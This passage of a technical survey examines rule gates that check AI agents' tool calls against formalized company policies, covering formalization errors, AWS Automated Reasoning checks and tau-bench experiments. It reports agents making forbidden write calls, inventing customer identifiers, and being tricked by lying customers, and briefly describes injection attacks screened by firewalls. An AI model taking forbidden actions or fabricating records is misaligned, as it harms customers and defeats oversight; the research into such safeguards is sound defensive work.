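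A company can estimate the rate of wrongful blocks before deployment by replaying recorded calls. Suppose the shop has 10,000 recorded calls that its staff consider correct, and the new rules would block none of them. If the calls are independent and future calls resemble them, the shop can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, about 26% of 1,000-step runs would include at least one wrongful block. To be equally confident that fewer than 3% of such runs would include one, the shop would need about 100,000 recorded calls with no wrongful blocks, and more if many of the calls came from the same few sessions.

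## How accurately written rules become logic

A solver proves things about formulas, but most companies write their rules in English, so a person or program must first translate each rule into a formula. This step is called formalization. Then, whenever an agent requests an action, a second step called fact extraction supplies values for the formula's variables, such as the number of hours since booking. An error in either step can make a gate permit a forbidden action even though its proof is valid.

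Each rule is formalized once, before deployment, so people have time to review and test the formula, but any mistake they miss affects every call the rule covers. Facts are extracted at every call, usually without human review. Extraction is reliable when the value comes straight from a database. But when a fact appears only in a conversation, a language model often has to find it and write it in the form the rule requires, and a model that is 99% accurate will misread about ten facts in every 1,000.

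### A rule that works in only one direction

Suppose an airline's policy says "Customers can cancel within 24 hours of booking" and mentions no exceptions. A natural way to formalize this is

booked at most 24 hours ago ⇒ cancellation allowed

where the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". At 10 hours the formula gives the correct answer. At 30 hours the left side is false, so the formula places no restriction on the right side, and the cancellation may be allowed or forbidden. A satisfiability gate asks only whether the cancellation *can* be allowed. The solver returns "satisfiable", and the gate permits a cancellation six hours after the deadline. It would do the same after 3,000 hours.

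People who read the English sentence understand that it also forbids late cancellations. The formula has to state this explicitly:

```
; one direction: permits early cancellations, forbids nothing
(assert (=> (<= hours 24) allowed))

; both directions: permits early ones and forbids late ones
(assert (= allowed (<= hours 24)))
```

The opposite mistake is to write only that an allowed cancellation must come within 24 hours. This forbids late cancellations but never establishes that early ones are allowed. The effect of each mistake depends on the gate:

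| Formula | Satisfiability gate | Entailment gate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours ⇒ allowed | Permits at 10 hours and, wrongly, at 30 | Permits at 10 hours, blocks at 30 |
| Allowed ⇒ within 24 hours | Permits at 10 hours, blocks at 30 | Blocks at 30 hours and, wrongly, at 10 |
| Allowed if and only if within 24 hours | Permits at 10 hours, blocks at 30 | Permits at 10 hours, blocks at 30 |

The two-way formula leads to contradictions if the policy has exceptions elsewhere. Suppose a later page lets customers cancel whenever the airline has cancelled the flight, and somebody formalizes this as a second "if and only if" rule. For a customer who booked 30 hours ago and whose flight the airline cancelled, one rule forbids the cancellation and the other allows it. As with contradictory records, an entailment gate that doesn't check for consistency will permit the cancellation. To avoid this,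 one formula has to list all the grounds for cancellation.

Even specialists can easily make mistakes of this kind. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* discusses a leave policy that should require more than 12 months of service but has a rule making every full-time employee eligible. It suggests either adding a rule that excludes people with 12 months or less, or adding the 12-month condition to the existing rule. Neither fix alone makes the checker reject a claim that a full-time employee with three months of service qualifies. The added rule contradicts the old one, so the result is IMPOSSIBLE. The edited rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else, so the result is SATISFIABLE. The policy needs both changes for the result to be INVALID, the verdict for a claim that the policy rules out.

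### Missing clauses, missing variables and mismatched units

Other translation errors are less subtle but can be just as hard to notice, because the gate keeps running. If the formal version of the airline's rule omits the clause about flights already flown, a customer can book, fly the first leg and cancel, all within 24 hours. The solver correctly proves that the cancellation complies with the formula, even though it breaks the written rule.

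Translating a rule into logic can also shift a threshold slightly. In another of AWS's examples, the source document requires "12+ months" of service, but the corrected formula requires *more than* 12. Most readers would take "12+" to include 12, so the formula wrongly excludes employees with exactly 12 complete months.

A rule can't use a fact for which the policy has no variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the claim may come out as VALID. Duplicate variables are also a problem. If one records an employee's "tenure" and the other "months of service", fact extraction may fill in the first while the rule uses the second.

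Mismatched units can cause errors at any call. A language model may record "5%" as 5 where the rule expects 0.05, or two years of service as 2 in a variable that counts months, which blocks someone who qualifies. It may also record a booking made two days ago as 2 in a variable that counts hours, so the booking wrongly passes the 24-hour test. Different names for the same thing cause similar errors, as when the bank's ban on transfers to "North Korea" misses the code "KP".

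### How often formulas disagree

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) measured how consistently a language model formalizes the same sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed several formulas for each of 64 written safety properties for AWS resources, and a solver grouped the formulas that were logically equivalent. For 44 properties, all the formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert deployed good and bad configurations to AWS, observed how AWS treated them, and then judged which formulas were acceptable.

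A simple way to choose among conflicting formulas is to take one from the largest group, but for 5 of the 20 properties this gave a formula too weak to catch all violations. One of these properties was that all methods in a certain programming interface must have logging enabled. The model wrote ten formulas for it, which fell into four groups. The largest group, with four formulas, required logging for every existing method, so an interface with no methods passed. Another group, with three formulas, also required at least one method. This smaller group was right because AWS counts an interface with no logging as a violation.

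Acar and Goldweber propose a method based on the fact that a formula stricter than the intended rule is safe to enforce, even if it blocks some legitimate configurations. Their program orders the formulas by strictness and starts with the strictest. At each step, it asks a language model whether the extra cases allowed by the next, weaker formula still satisfy the written property. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly answers "yes", because a wrong "no" leaves the program with a formula that is stricter than necessary.

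The method, which asks a model only about the difference between two neighbouring formulas, chose a safe formula for all 20 disputed properties. Of these, 18 matched the expert's choice and 2 were too strict. The same model did much worse when the researchers asked it whether each formula as a whole was strict enough. For 5 properties it accepted a formula that was too weak, and for 6 others it rejected every formula.

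The method still makes mistakes. In a larger test on 152 statements with conflicting formulas, a language model flagged 13 of the method's choices as suspicious, and the researchers checked those by hand. In three cases, the model had wrongly accepted a weaker formula. In the other ten, none of the proposed formulas was strict enough, so choosing a different one would not have helped. The same model wrote the formulas, judged them and flagged the suspicious choices, so some misreadings may have gone unnoticed.

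Researchers who formalize policies for agents also report mistakes. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' plans and actions. Its developers spent a few hours formalizing the policies for each of three benchmarks, mostly reading the policy and checking generated output. They later had to correct some rules and add missing ones. Winston and colleagues made four attempts to encode the airline policy for their experiment.

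### Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS service in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, compares a model's answers with a written policy and has to perform both translations. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model divides it into passages and turns each into variables and rules. Every variable has a type, such as whole number or true-or-false, and an English description. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The customer can read the rules as structured English, correct them and test them before using the policy.

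At runtime, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and claims. For the answer "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50, and the claim is that entry is allowed. An SMT solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing, so differences in wording don't count as disagreement. Each reading's confidence score is the share of translations that support it. By default all three must agree, but AWS customers can lower this threshold to get more verdicts at a higher risk of error.

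The service returns the first of these verdicts that applies:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or its translation is too long to process |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few of the translations agree |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The policy has no variables for what the text says |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the policy |
| INVALID | The policy and premises rule the claim out |
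| VALID | The claim follows from the policy and premises |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim may be true or false |

When a translation is ambiguous, the service returns two readings and a case in which they differ, so the application can ask the user what they meant. AWS says the service works in "detect mode only", meaning it doesn't block anything itself and the developer's application decides what to do with each verdict.

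AWS's researchers illustrate the service with a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the "final expense". Visitors can buy credit at 60 cents per dollar of admission to cover up to half the fee, but anyone who uses credit gets at most 25% off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no. Without credit, the visit costs $35.75, so the answer seems right, and two Claude models from 2025 accepted it. The solver found that $35.40 is enough if the senior uses credit. With the 25% discount, the fee is $38.125, including the processing fee. The senior buys $15 of credit for $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of about $35.34 with tax.

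The answer in this example also depends on how the rule is translated into logic. In the formula, "final expense" means the $32.125 the visitor actually spends. If the park taxes the whole $38.125 fee instead, the visit with credit costs about $35.94, and the chatbot was right. The solver can do the arithmetic for either reading but can't determine which one the park intended.

### What the 99% figure measures

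*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service "exceeds 99% soundness". A later version, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed results from a test based on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. The team kept 377 correct answers and assembled 186 that the service should not approve, mostly by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory ones. They ran each of the 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

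The service wrongly approved an answer in 10 of its 1,689 decisions. The team defines soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, which gives 99.4%. In logic, "soundness" usually means that a method never proves anything false, but here it is a measured rate. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67%, because two thirds of the answers were correct.

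The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. It withheld approval from the other 85%, often because the translations disagreed or the answer left out a condition. The comparison with other methods shows the trade-off:

| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
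| Three translations, two agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% |
| One translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| One language model as judge, with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% |

With a single translation, the service does about as well as three language models that read the document and vote. Requiring three translations to agree removes 17 of the 27 wrongful approvals but also loses 148 correct answers.

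Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. This rate depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, which in the test was a third of the time. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and the service makes errors at the same rates, then out of 10,000 answers it will approve about 1,420 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, so about one approval in 160 will be wrong. The other 8,570 or so answers will need revision or a person's attention.

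An and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the service's feedback helps a language model revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers with a VALID verdict rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. The service itself gave those verdicts, so the increase doesn't show how many revised answers were correct. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. The researchers also acknowledge that their artificial errors may not resemble those language models make.

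The benchmark measured both translations together, since nobody had reviewed the automatically generated policies. A small case study on Ryanair's refund policy gives some idea of what review adds. Researchers tested the service on 62 items before and after people spent several hours correcting the formal policy. The service wrongly approved 2 answers before the corrections and none after, and the share of correct answers it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test included only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrongful approvals could still be as high as about 15%. The reviewers had also already seen around two thirds of the items while making their corrections.

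The review uncovered errors that a solver can help find. Under one rule, passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated got no refund, while under another, passengers who were denied boarding did. The second was meant as an exception to the first, but the translation made both absolute, so a question about denied boarding came back as IMPOSSIBLE. The reviewers also had to interpret ambiguous English. The policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight qualifies.

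### Rules that are unclear in English

Sometimes no translation is correct because the original rule has no single meaning. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates English into rules about the order of events, removed 48% of the examples in existing benchmarks because they were ambiguous or inconsistent. The system then reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on the two most strictly filtered datasets. These results are encouraging for clear sentences but provide little evidence about sentences like those removed. For driving laws, the main difficulty was matching the words of the law to the available variables.

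Kiro, AWS's programming environment, checks for unclear rules before anyone writes code. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of defect in software requirements: the wrong level of detail, ambiguity, inconsistency and incompleteness. The wrong level of detail includes statements too vague to test, such as "the system shall support authentication". AWS found that most requirements drafted from a first conversation with an agent are too vague to be worth translating into logic, so a language model rewrites them first.

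Kiro then has a model translate each requirement into logic repeatedly, and a solver groups the equivalent formulas. If nearly all the formulas agree, Kiro keeps the majority version. If they have many different meanings, it discards them all, and someone has to reword the requirement. If two meanings dominate, it prompts the user to choose between them. For example, if a requirement says to "remove the record" of a property, the user chooses whether the record should disappear entirely or stay available for audits.

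The solver also checks for conflicts between requirements. For example, an online shop must fulfil every order that is in stock, but must not fulfil an order that has been cancelled and refunded. Each rule seems sensible alone, but they conflict when a customer resubmits a cancelled order. Some of the conflicts a solver finds can never arise in practice, because the requirements omit facts that everybody in the business knows, such as that a customer can't cancel an order before submitting it. Kiro prompts a language model to supply these facts and keeps those the model suggests often enough. Its developers think this part of the analysis needs the most improvement.

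Business rules for agents have the same gaps. Dickson, the analyst CBINEWS quotes on AWS Greenlight, says that many policies are known only to long-serving employees or exist as unwritten exceptions. A language model can't formalize these exceptions because no document contains them.

### Platzer's objection

AWS Greenlight uses a language model to draft rules from a company's documents. In IEEE Spectrum's December 2026 article on the service, the computer scientist André Platzer objects that nobody can ever be sure a formula correctly captures the English.

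Strictly speaking, he is right. A solver can compare two formulas, but an English sentence isn't a formula, so no proof can show that a formula matches it. Kiro's developers likewise write that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Other approaches have the same problem. A programmer who codes the refund rule by hand may also misread it, and an agent that has the rule only in its prompt interprets it again on every call. A formula at least stays the same, so people can check it for errors in several ways.

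One way to find errors in the formalization is to generate tests from it. A solver can produce cases along with the verdict the formal policy gives for each. For the one-way cancellation rule, it might produce a customer who booked 30 hours ago and report that cancellation is possible. An airline employee would see that this is wrong. Because the solver computed the verdict directly from the rules, the fault must lie in the formalization and not in fact extraction. Such tests are good at exposing wrong thresholds and rules that work in only one direction. They can't expose a missing variable, such as whether a doctor's note is fake in the homework policy, because the solver varies only the variables that exist.

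Counterexamples work in a similar way but start from a property that the rule's owner cares about, such as "nobody who has flown can cancel". If the formula lacks the clause about flown flights, the solver returns a customer who has flown and can still cancel. But the owner has to think of the property, and may forget the same clause that the formalization left out. Kiro avoids this by showing users scenarios that their requirements accept or reject, so users don't need to supply a property. There are usually far too many scenarios to show, so a language model picks the ones it rates as surprising, and it may leave out the one that would reveal an error.

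Replaying past calls can reveal problems nobody thought of, because real records contain unexpected spellings, odd units and exceptions that employees grant without a written rule. If the replay starts from the original conversations, it also tests fact extraction. But replaying only calls that employees consider correct will not expose a rule that is too permissive. In a satisfiability gate, the one-way cancellation rule blocks nothing, so it would pass this test. The company also needs to replay requests that its employees refused, though those won't cover violations nobody has tried yet.

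A person who understands the formula can catch missing clauses and variables by comparing it with the source document. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested how well people review changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy was 39% without help and 93% when people had a readable summary of the requests each policy allowed. A language model wrote these summaries by simplifying the results of a mathematical analysis of the policy. The paper also found that language models alone explain policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. A company that asks a model to explain its own formula may therefore get a description of the intended rule instead of the rule the model wrote.

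Automatic cross-checks take less of people's time. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes a method that translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then uses a solver to compare the two formulas. They tested it on legal texts, including the Texas Transportation Code. A difference between the formulas points to an error in one of the steps. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because a model that consistently reads "within 24 hours" as a one-way rule can produce the same wrong formula both times.

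All of these checks work best on formalization, which a company can correct before deployment. Tests of fact extraction can estimate the error rate but can't prevent the next error. Requiring several translations to agree helps, but it causes the delays and lost answers that AWS measured. Where possible, it is safer to take facts such as the booking time directly from a database than to translate them from text.

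## Experiments that check one tool call at a time

Since 2025, researchers have measured the effect of gates by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without one. Most used a simulated airline whose customers sometimes ask for things the rules forbid. In these experiments, whether the gate uses a solver seems to matter less than where it gets its facts and what the agent does after the gate blocks a call.

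### The simulated airline

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve customers under a company's rules. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has the company's written policy in its instructions and tools for reading and changing a database. The airline version has 50 tasks, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of its tools change the database, for example by booking or cancelling a flight. A request to use one of these six tools is called a write call.

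A gate makes a difference only where the tool would let a forbidden call through. The tools already enforce some of the rules. For example, if the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the policy. The number of free bags depends on the customer's membership and cabin, but the booking tool charges for however many bags the agent enters.

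At the end of a conversation, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one outcome, which removes the need for a human judge. But a run can pass even though the agent broke a rule. If the agent processes a return without getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires, the database ends up the same as if the customer had confirmed.

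The benchmark measures an agent's consistency with pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of a task's n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds in three of four runs scores 75% at k = 1, 50% at k = 2 and zero at k = 4.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company to the original benchmark's airline and shop. The phone company's simulated customers have their own tools, such as a switch for their phone's airplane mode. The paper also reports that in the original benchmark's shop tasks, the model simulating the customer had an error rate of 40%, with critical errors in 12%.

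The airline tasks have faults too. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the original 50. According to its companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. If a gate correctly blocks such a cancellation, the agent fails the task. Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, has since released corrections, which Barres dates to March 18, 2026.

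### A solver in front of every call

Winston and colleagues ran the most direct test of a solver as a gate, using the airline tasks from τ²-bench. The airline has 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and the researchers ran each of the 50 tasks four times with the gate and four times without it.

The formal policy, written in SMT-LIB, has variables for what the agent can observe, such as the booking time and the customer's membership tier. It also has a true-or-false variable for each decision, such as whether a cancellation is allowed, and formulas that connect the observations to the decisions. For each tool, an expert lists the variables the gate needs and the decision that must be true. The gate doesn't check calls to tools without restrictions.

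When the agent makes a call, another model, GPT-4o, reads the conversation and the call's arguments and fills in the variables. The program adds these values to the policy, asserts that the call is allowed and runs Z3. If the result is satisfiable, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the gate blocks it and sends the agent the unsatisfiable core as an explanation. The agent can revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the customer.

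Getting the policy into SMT-LIB took four attempts:

1. A language model wrote the formulas directly. They contained syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules.
2. The model received Z3's error messages and repaired its code. This produced 50 to 60 lines that ran but left out many essential rules. A missing rule causes no error message, so this method had no way to detect one.
3. AWS's Automated Reasoning tool produced about 600 lines, which covered around 95% of the policy according to a language model acting as judge. But its cancellation rule worked in only one direction, so the gate let late cancellations through.
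4. The researchers gave the AWS tool extra instructions about strictness and then corrected its output by hand. They added missing definitions, converted timestamps and repaired one-way rules that they discovered by running the benchmark.

The experiment used the fourth version. The researchers had corrected it using the same tasks they then evaluated it on, so the results may be better than they would be on new requests.

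About half of the agent's write calls were invalid without the gate, compared with 29% with it. The agent also made somewhat fewer correct write calls with the gate.

Average task success was slightly higher with the gate, and the agent was more consistent. The rate of success in all four runs of a task was 26% lower than the single-run success rate with the gate, and 40% lower without it. For example, if the single-run rate had been 50% in both cases, the agent would have succeeded in all four runs on about 37% of tasks with the gate and 30% without it. That difference is three or four of the 50 tasks, and the paper gives no margin of error.

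### Why 29% of the write calls were still invalid

Many invalid calls got past the solver even though it checked every one. Winston and colleagues don't break these calls down by cause, but their design allows for several.

Some of the calls counted as invalid probably broke no rule. The paper measures precision and recall against the write calls that the benchmark expects, so booking the wrong flight on the right day would seem to count as an invalid call, though the policy permits it. Some of the expected calls may also have been wrong, since the paper appeared two days after Sierra corrected the benchmark's tasks and the runs probably used the older ones.

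The gate may also have permitted some forbidden calls. It checked for satisfiability, so if GPT-4o left a variable empty, the solver could assign any value that allowed the call.

GPT-4o may also have filled in a wrong value. In one of the airline tasks, the customer lies about the circumstances to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. If GPT-4o fills in a false booking time that the customer gave, the solver's proof is valid but doesn't apply to the actual booking. The formal policy may also still have had gaps, because the benchmark exposes only the mistakes that its 50 tasks trigger.

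Researchers could separate these causes by saving the values for each invalid call and checking the call again with values from the database. If the solver then finds the call forbidden, the fault was in fact extraction. If it finds the call permitted, either the formal policy has a gap or the call was a mistake that no rule covers. *NOMOS* partly addresses this by using separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, instead of the ones its gate enforces to count violations in the recorded calls of both the gated and the ungated agent. These reference rules can have gaps too, and the researchers added two of the shop's rules only after an audit.

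### Gates in ordinary code

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested four gates on the corrected airline tasks. Each gate is a small Python function that reads the database itself and contains no solver or language model. The agent, GPT-4o mini (a cheap model from 2024), ran each task five times. The gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

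Blocking an agent's actions helps it finish more tasks because, in 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Once the agent has cancelled a reservation it should have left alone, the task has failed whatever happens next. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

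The researchers also checked every block against the correct solution, including those of a fifth gate that they had left out of the final set:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage charges follow the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Restrictions on basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 |
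| Number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the benefit. Removing any of the other four slightly improved task success. Some of these differences are probably chance, because one of the four, the passenger gate, never blocked a correct call. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It applied its rule consistently, but the rule was wrong, and a solver given the same rule would have made the same mistakes.

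On the task where the customer lied, agents with the cancellation gate succeeded in all 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded in at most one of 16. The gate looked up the reservation and ignored what the customer had said. In the Z3 experiment, by contrast, a language model had to decide which account of the facts to pass on.

The gates also seemed to help a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which went from 61.2% to 71.6%. But the researchers ran this test only once, and the margin of error on the gain reaches almost to zero. Gates made no clear difference on eight of the shop's tasks, because the shop's tools already refuse most forbidden calls. The study didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. It also didn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of the explanation the agent receives with the block.

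People wrote those gates by hand. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system in which language models write them. A model first works out which policy passages apply to which tool and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The system then turns the examples into tests, and a model writes Python code for each tool, revising it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

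The researchers checked the code with 61 tests of their own. The best model's code passed 82% of them when people matched the passages to the tools, and 75% when a model did. With the fully automatic version, the agent's success rate on 22 airline tasks rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it completed in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action, without blocking anything, raised that share only to 27.3%.

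All 22 tasks involved a request that breaks the policy. A gate that blocked every write call would probably also have done well on them, since the right response is usually to leave the database unchanged. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often the generated code blocks legitimate requests.

Language models may have since become better at this work. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the airline policy into 16 rules in a single step, and the rules passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Nguyen's *VerAct* reports much worse results for generated code. Over 28,080 simulated runs, agents with generated guard code succeeded without breaking a constraint only 15.4% of the time, compared with 80.1% for agents with a symbolic checker. Code and logic that express the same rule give the same result when the facts are complete, so a gap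 this large probably comes from how the rules were written.

### Screening calls for known attacks

A gate can also check for signs of an attack without using the company's rules. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that extracts all the text from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns, such as commands hidden in a database query. It then checks the call against any rules the company has set for the format of its arguments. The firewall allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides.

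It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, with 99% of calls finishing within 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice the delay, because a language model typically needs at least a second to respond. The researchers drew the attacks from documented techniques, which are also the kind of material used to write pattern lists, and they acknowledge that new variants may get through.

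The firewall also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary database queries containing the word "OR", which attackers use to make a query return more data than it should. At that rate, about 21% of sessions with 20 calls would include at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

### Proving the gate correct in advance

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, move the logical work to the time before deployment. A user describes a rule in English, and a language model writes a Python function to enforce it. The model also writes a formal contract for the function. The system then looks for ambiguities in the rule, tests the code, and passes it to Nagini, a program that tries to prove that Python code meets its contract. In the usual notation, Nagini has to prove

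{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the preconditions C_pre hold when program p starts, the postconditions C_post hold when it finishes. Take the rule that an agent may email only company addresses. A suitable postcondition is that whenever the function returns "allow", every recipient on its list has a company address. Nagini can prove this for all possible lists at once. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work.

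The function runs quickly, but a language model fills in its arguments at runtime and can get them wrong. In one example from the researchers' prompt, an agent is told to email alex@example.com and a woman named Dona. The text doesn't give Dona's address, but the expected output lists it as dona@example.com. If the agent then sends the message to a different, private address, the verified function will have approved a made-up one.

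The researchers tested the system on a benchmark of attacks on agents, such as instructions planted in a tool's results. For comparison, they had a language model judge directly whether each action broke the rules:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded with no defense | Tasks completed with a language model as judge | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
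| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Both defenses stopped every attack, but the agents finished more of their legitimate work with VeriGuard. It isn't clear how much the proofs contributed. When the researchers added the parts of the system one at a time, the share of successful attacks reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof could still prevent failures that the benchmark's attacks don't trigger, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

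On a benchmark of access to patient records, VeriGuard made no mistakes. On a second benchmark, with rules for what each user may do on websites, it caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its blocks were wrong. Miculicich and colleagues warn that a person has to check the contract, because a language model wrote it.

### After a block

How the gate responds to a violation had a large effect on how many tasks the agent finished. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses:

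| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call, with no explanation | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain the violation and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

The block makes the agent safe, and the explanation accounts for most of the difference in completed tasks. An unsatisfiable core could serve as the explanation, but none of these studies compared one with a plain sentence written by a programmer.

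Explanations don't always help the agent find a permitted way forward. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, one task failed in all five runs because the same gate kept blocking the agent. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 2,970 simulated airline and shop conversations, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The gate was the agent's own model with a different prompt. It checked each proposed action against the policy and sent back its objections. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went ahead anyway, which happened in 28 conversations.

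With GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the checker caught 94.1% of the forbidden calls. The paper also describes this as violations intercepted in up to 94% of episodes, but it defines the rate per proposed call. Task success barely changed. On the airline tasks, the same model completed 22.7% without checks and 23.3% with them. The checked agents, which also had a separate planning step, used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers usually charge for.

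The paper reports that agents recovered from a block at best about a fifth of the time and almost never in the shop, but these figures overstate the harm the blocks did. The models failed at most tasks with or without a block. Across all conversations with a checker, agents succeeded 18.7% of the time when it had rejected something and 21.3% of the time when nothing had gone wrong. Success fell to 7.7% when a conversation included both a rejection and a tool error. The result for safety rejections of GPT-OSS-20B in the shop comes from only three cases. *Soteria* checks an agent's plan as well as its actions, which may avoid some dead ends.

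Sah and colleagues also counted the runs that succeeded without breaking a rule. For GPT-OSS-20B, these made up at most 0.7% of tasks in every setting. The rate was this low in the shop mainly because the model invented identifiers, which it did in 93.7% of its conversations. In one, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, the tool accepted these details, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

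The checker caught 94% of forbidden calls, yet almost every conversation contained an invented identifier. The likely explanation is that the checker's prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs those tools to establish who the customer is. A search for an invented person would then have counted as permitted.

Sah and colleagues propose that a program should check where each identifier came from. In simplified form, such a gate could look like this:

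```
for each name, postal code or ID in the call:
    if it appears in no earlier tool result
    and in no message from the customer:
        block the call
```

This needs a record of the conversation but no solver, and it would have stopped the search for John Doe. It wouldn't stop a customer from giving somebody else's name.

### When a solver adds something to plain code

None of these studies tested a solver and ordinary code with the same rules, facts and agent. The gains from Z3 and from the Python functions can't be compared directly because the agents, task versions and measures all differed. Where the facts are complete, the two kinds of gate would make the same decisions anyway.

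Most rules in these simulations are easy to code. *PROBE* (2026), which uses a different simulated airline, has 20 policies, and ordinary programs can check 16 of them. The other four require interpreting language, such as deciding whether the customer clearly agreed to a change or whether the agent revealed internal prices. A solver wouldn't help with those, because a language model would first have to read the conversation and turn its judgment into a true-or-false value.

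For a single call, a solver is most useful when a fact is missing, because an entailment gate can check whether that fact could change the decision. The University of Washington experiment used a satisfiability gate, so it didn't test this advantage.

A solver could also search for a permitted alternative. Suppose an airline accepts at most one travel certificate and two gift cards per booking, and the agent tries to pay with three gift cards. Plain code can reject the call and name the limit. A solver can also search the customer's certificates and cards for a permitted combination that covers the fare, or prove that there is none. This might help agents that get stuck after a call is blocked, but none of these experiments tried it.

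If neither of these applies, a programmer can write the rule as a short function that reads the database, and use a solver beforehand to look for mistakes in the function. This is close to VeriGuard's design, except that the facts would not pass through a language model.

### What small simulations leave out

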